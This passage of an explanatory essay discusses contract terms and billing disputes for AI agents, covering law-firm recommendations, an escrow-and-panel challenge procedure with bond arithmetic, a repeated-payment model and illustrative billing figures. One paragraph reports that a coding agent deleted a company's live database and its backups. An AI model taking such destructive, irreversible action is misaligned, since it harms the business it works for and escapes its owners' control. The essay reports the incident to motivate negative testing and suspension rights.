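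Mayer Brown also wants contracts to separate four promises: delivering the system, keeping it running, the agent's own performance, and the benefit to the business. A contractor can keep the first three and still save the customer no money. In the firm's example of paying for the benefit directly, each second cut from a process is worth $100 a month to the customer, and the contractor could receive $50 of that each month for a set period.

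Contractors can fairly reply, as Mayer Brown points out, that their results depend on the client to provide data, give access to its systems and change how its staff work. The firm recommends listing these dependencies in the contract. A contractor that blames one of them for a missed target should have to report the problem promptly, continue whatever work it can and show that the client's failure caused the miss. If the bakery owner forgot to connect her mail account, the provider would have to tell her on Tuesday rather than wait until the test failed on Friday.

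*Agentic AI contracts*, written for customers by the Australian firm Lander & Rogers, concentrates on what an agent must not do. It recommends "negative testing" as a condition of acceptance, meaning that the customer gives the agent improper instructions and checks that it refuses. It cites the software company PocketOS, whose founder said in April 2026 that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The company had to rebuild from a three-month-old copy. Testing whether the agent's code worked would not have revealed that risk. For the bakery, an equivalent test would be to tell the agent to delete all orders and see whether it asks the owner first.

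Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*, from October 2025, discusses the interests of both sides and suggests running the agent in "shadow mode", alongside the existing process but without affecting live decisions, until its performance has been validated. For example, Fin could draft answers that only the bakery owner sees. After 100 drafts, she would know roughly how often it was wrong, before paying for any wrong answers. The firm also describes a right for the customer to suspend an agent immediately, even if the vendor disagrees, and deadlines for retraining a model that goes wrong.

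These proposals don't show how often vendors agree to such terms. Lander & Rogers expects the result to depend on the customer's bargaining power, and a bakery that pays $0.99 a case has almost none.

### Stakes, challenges and a panel

Tomašev and colleagues propose a procedure that would take the decision away from whoever controls the bill. It could also cover work that nobody can prove correct, unlike the travel contract in which a valid proof released the fee. For the bakery page, it might work like this:

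1. Before work starts, the provider puts a $100 stake into escrow. The owner's $600 fee goes there too.
2. The agent delivers the page, and a seven-day challenge period begins.
3. If the owner does nothing, the page counts as accepted. The provider receives the fee and gets its stake back.
4. If she objects in time, she must post a bond of $100 to match the stake.
5. A panel examines the page and decides who gets the money.

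Silence counts as acceptance here, as it does with Fin, but it is better evidence that the work was satisfactory because the owner has $600 at risk and a good reason to look at the page. Fin's shopper gains nothing by reporting a useless answer, and the business paying for the answer may never have seen it.

The bond is there to discourage weak challenges. Suppose the loser's $100 goes to the winner, and a successful challenge also returns the fee. If the owner's chance of winning is *q*, she can expect to gain $700 × *q* and lose $100 × (1 − *q*), so a challenge pays off whenever *q* is above 12.5%. For a fee *F* and a bond *B*, the general condition is

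*q* > *B* / (*F* + 2*B*).

Increasing the bond to $600 raises the threshold to 33%, and no bond can raise it above 50%. So the bond deters an owner with a hopeless case, but not one who likes the page and still thinks the panel might side with her. A large bond also keeps out an honest owner who doesn't have the cash. The procedure doesn't help with faults that appear after the window closes, such as the missing order limit she discovers on a busy Saturday.

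A panel is too expensive for small jobs. Three reviewers cost $156, which is about a quarter of the page's price and more than 150 times the price of a Fin resolution. But a business could contest a whole month's charges at once. Suppose it paid $990 for 1,000 resolutions, and one reviewer reads a random 50 of them. At two minutes each and $60 an hour, the review would cost $100. If 10 of the 50 were unresolved, the provider would refund 20% of the bill, or $198. The true share of unresolved cases could be anywhere from about 11% to 33%, so the parties should agree beforehand to accept the sample's figure.

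There is no record of disputes under this procedure to show how often panels decide correctly or whether requesters bother to challenge bad work.

### Why a requester with the last word may still pay

Without escrow or a panel, the owner decides whether to pay after seeing the finished work. The duty of good faith does little to stop her from refusing dishonestly, but she may still pay because she wants the provider to work for her again.

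Economists describe this with a simple condition. Let *b* be the payment she could refuse. Let *S* be what it is worth to her, in each period, to keep this provider instead of turning to her next best option. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to the next period compared with this one. If she refuses to pay and the provider never works for her again, she saves *b* now and loses

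δ*S* + δ²*S* + δ³*S* + … = δ*S* / (1 − δ).

So she pays if *b* ≤ δ*S* / (1 − δ).

Suppose the payment is $100 and the relationship is worth $20 a month to the client. If her monthly discount factor δ is 0.9, the future relationship is worth $180 to her and she pays, but at 0.8 it is worth only $80 and she refuses. She pays when δ is above *b* / (*b* + *S*), or about 0.83, where *b* is the payment and *S* is the monthly value of the relationship. Her δ may be low because she is impatient or because she is unsure whether she will need more work. If there is a 20% chance each month that she will have no further use for the provider, her δ cannot be above 0.8.

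A provider that suspects a low δ can ask for part of the money in advance. At δ = 0.8, it could charge $20 before starting and leave $80 to her judgement.

The condition is hard to meet for one-off jobs. An owner who needs a single page has an *S* of zero and no selfish reason to pay for it afterwards, unless other providers would hear of her refusal. *S* is also small if a dozen agents could do the next job equally well. Competition among agents benefits requesters in most ways, but it makes their promises to pay less believable.

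The calculation also depends on the provider being able to recognise an unfair refusal. If the owner rejects a design on grounds of taste, the provider can't tell whether she is being dishonest or fussy. Dropping her after one rejection would sometimes end a good relationship, while tolerating several would let a dishonest requester get some work for free.

Viktor and Manus decide whether to refund a customer's credits, and each has more reason to be generous to a customer who pays every month than to one who has just cancelled.

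### Data that would settle the argument

Providers already hold most of the records needed to tell whether their billing rules are fair. For each type of charge, they could publish how many cases they billed, how many customers contested and why, and who decided each dispute and how. If a provider rejected nearly every complaint while outside reviewers of the same cases upheld half of them, customers would have good grounds to demand that someone else decide disputes.

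Few businesses will spend ten minutes disputing a $0.99 charge, so a low rate of complaints could mean either that the count is accurate or that nobody checks it. Besides contested charges, researchers would need to examine a random sample of uncontested cases in which the shopper stopped replying. They could ask those shoppers whether they got what they needed, and check whether they called or emailed about the same problem in the following weeks. The second check matters because angry shoppers may not answer a survey.

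Suppose a follow-up of 1,000 silent conversations found that the agent had solved the problem in 800 of them. Suppose also that a verifying model passed 90% of those 800 and 30% of the other 200.

| Billing rule | Cases billed | Billed but unsolved | Solved but not billed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silence counts as a resolution | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 0 |
| A model must also pass the conversation | 780 | 60 (8%) | 80 |

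With these invented figures, the model would remove most of the wrong charges, but the provider would do some work for free. If 98% of silent shoppers were satisfied, the second judge would hardly be worth having. Researchers could use the same sample to test the judge's independence. They would give the same conversations to Zendesk's model and to one the customers had chosen, then count how often each passed a case that the shopper called unsolved.
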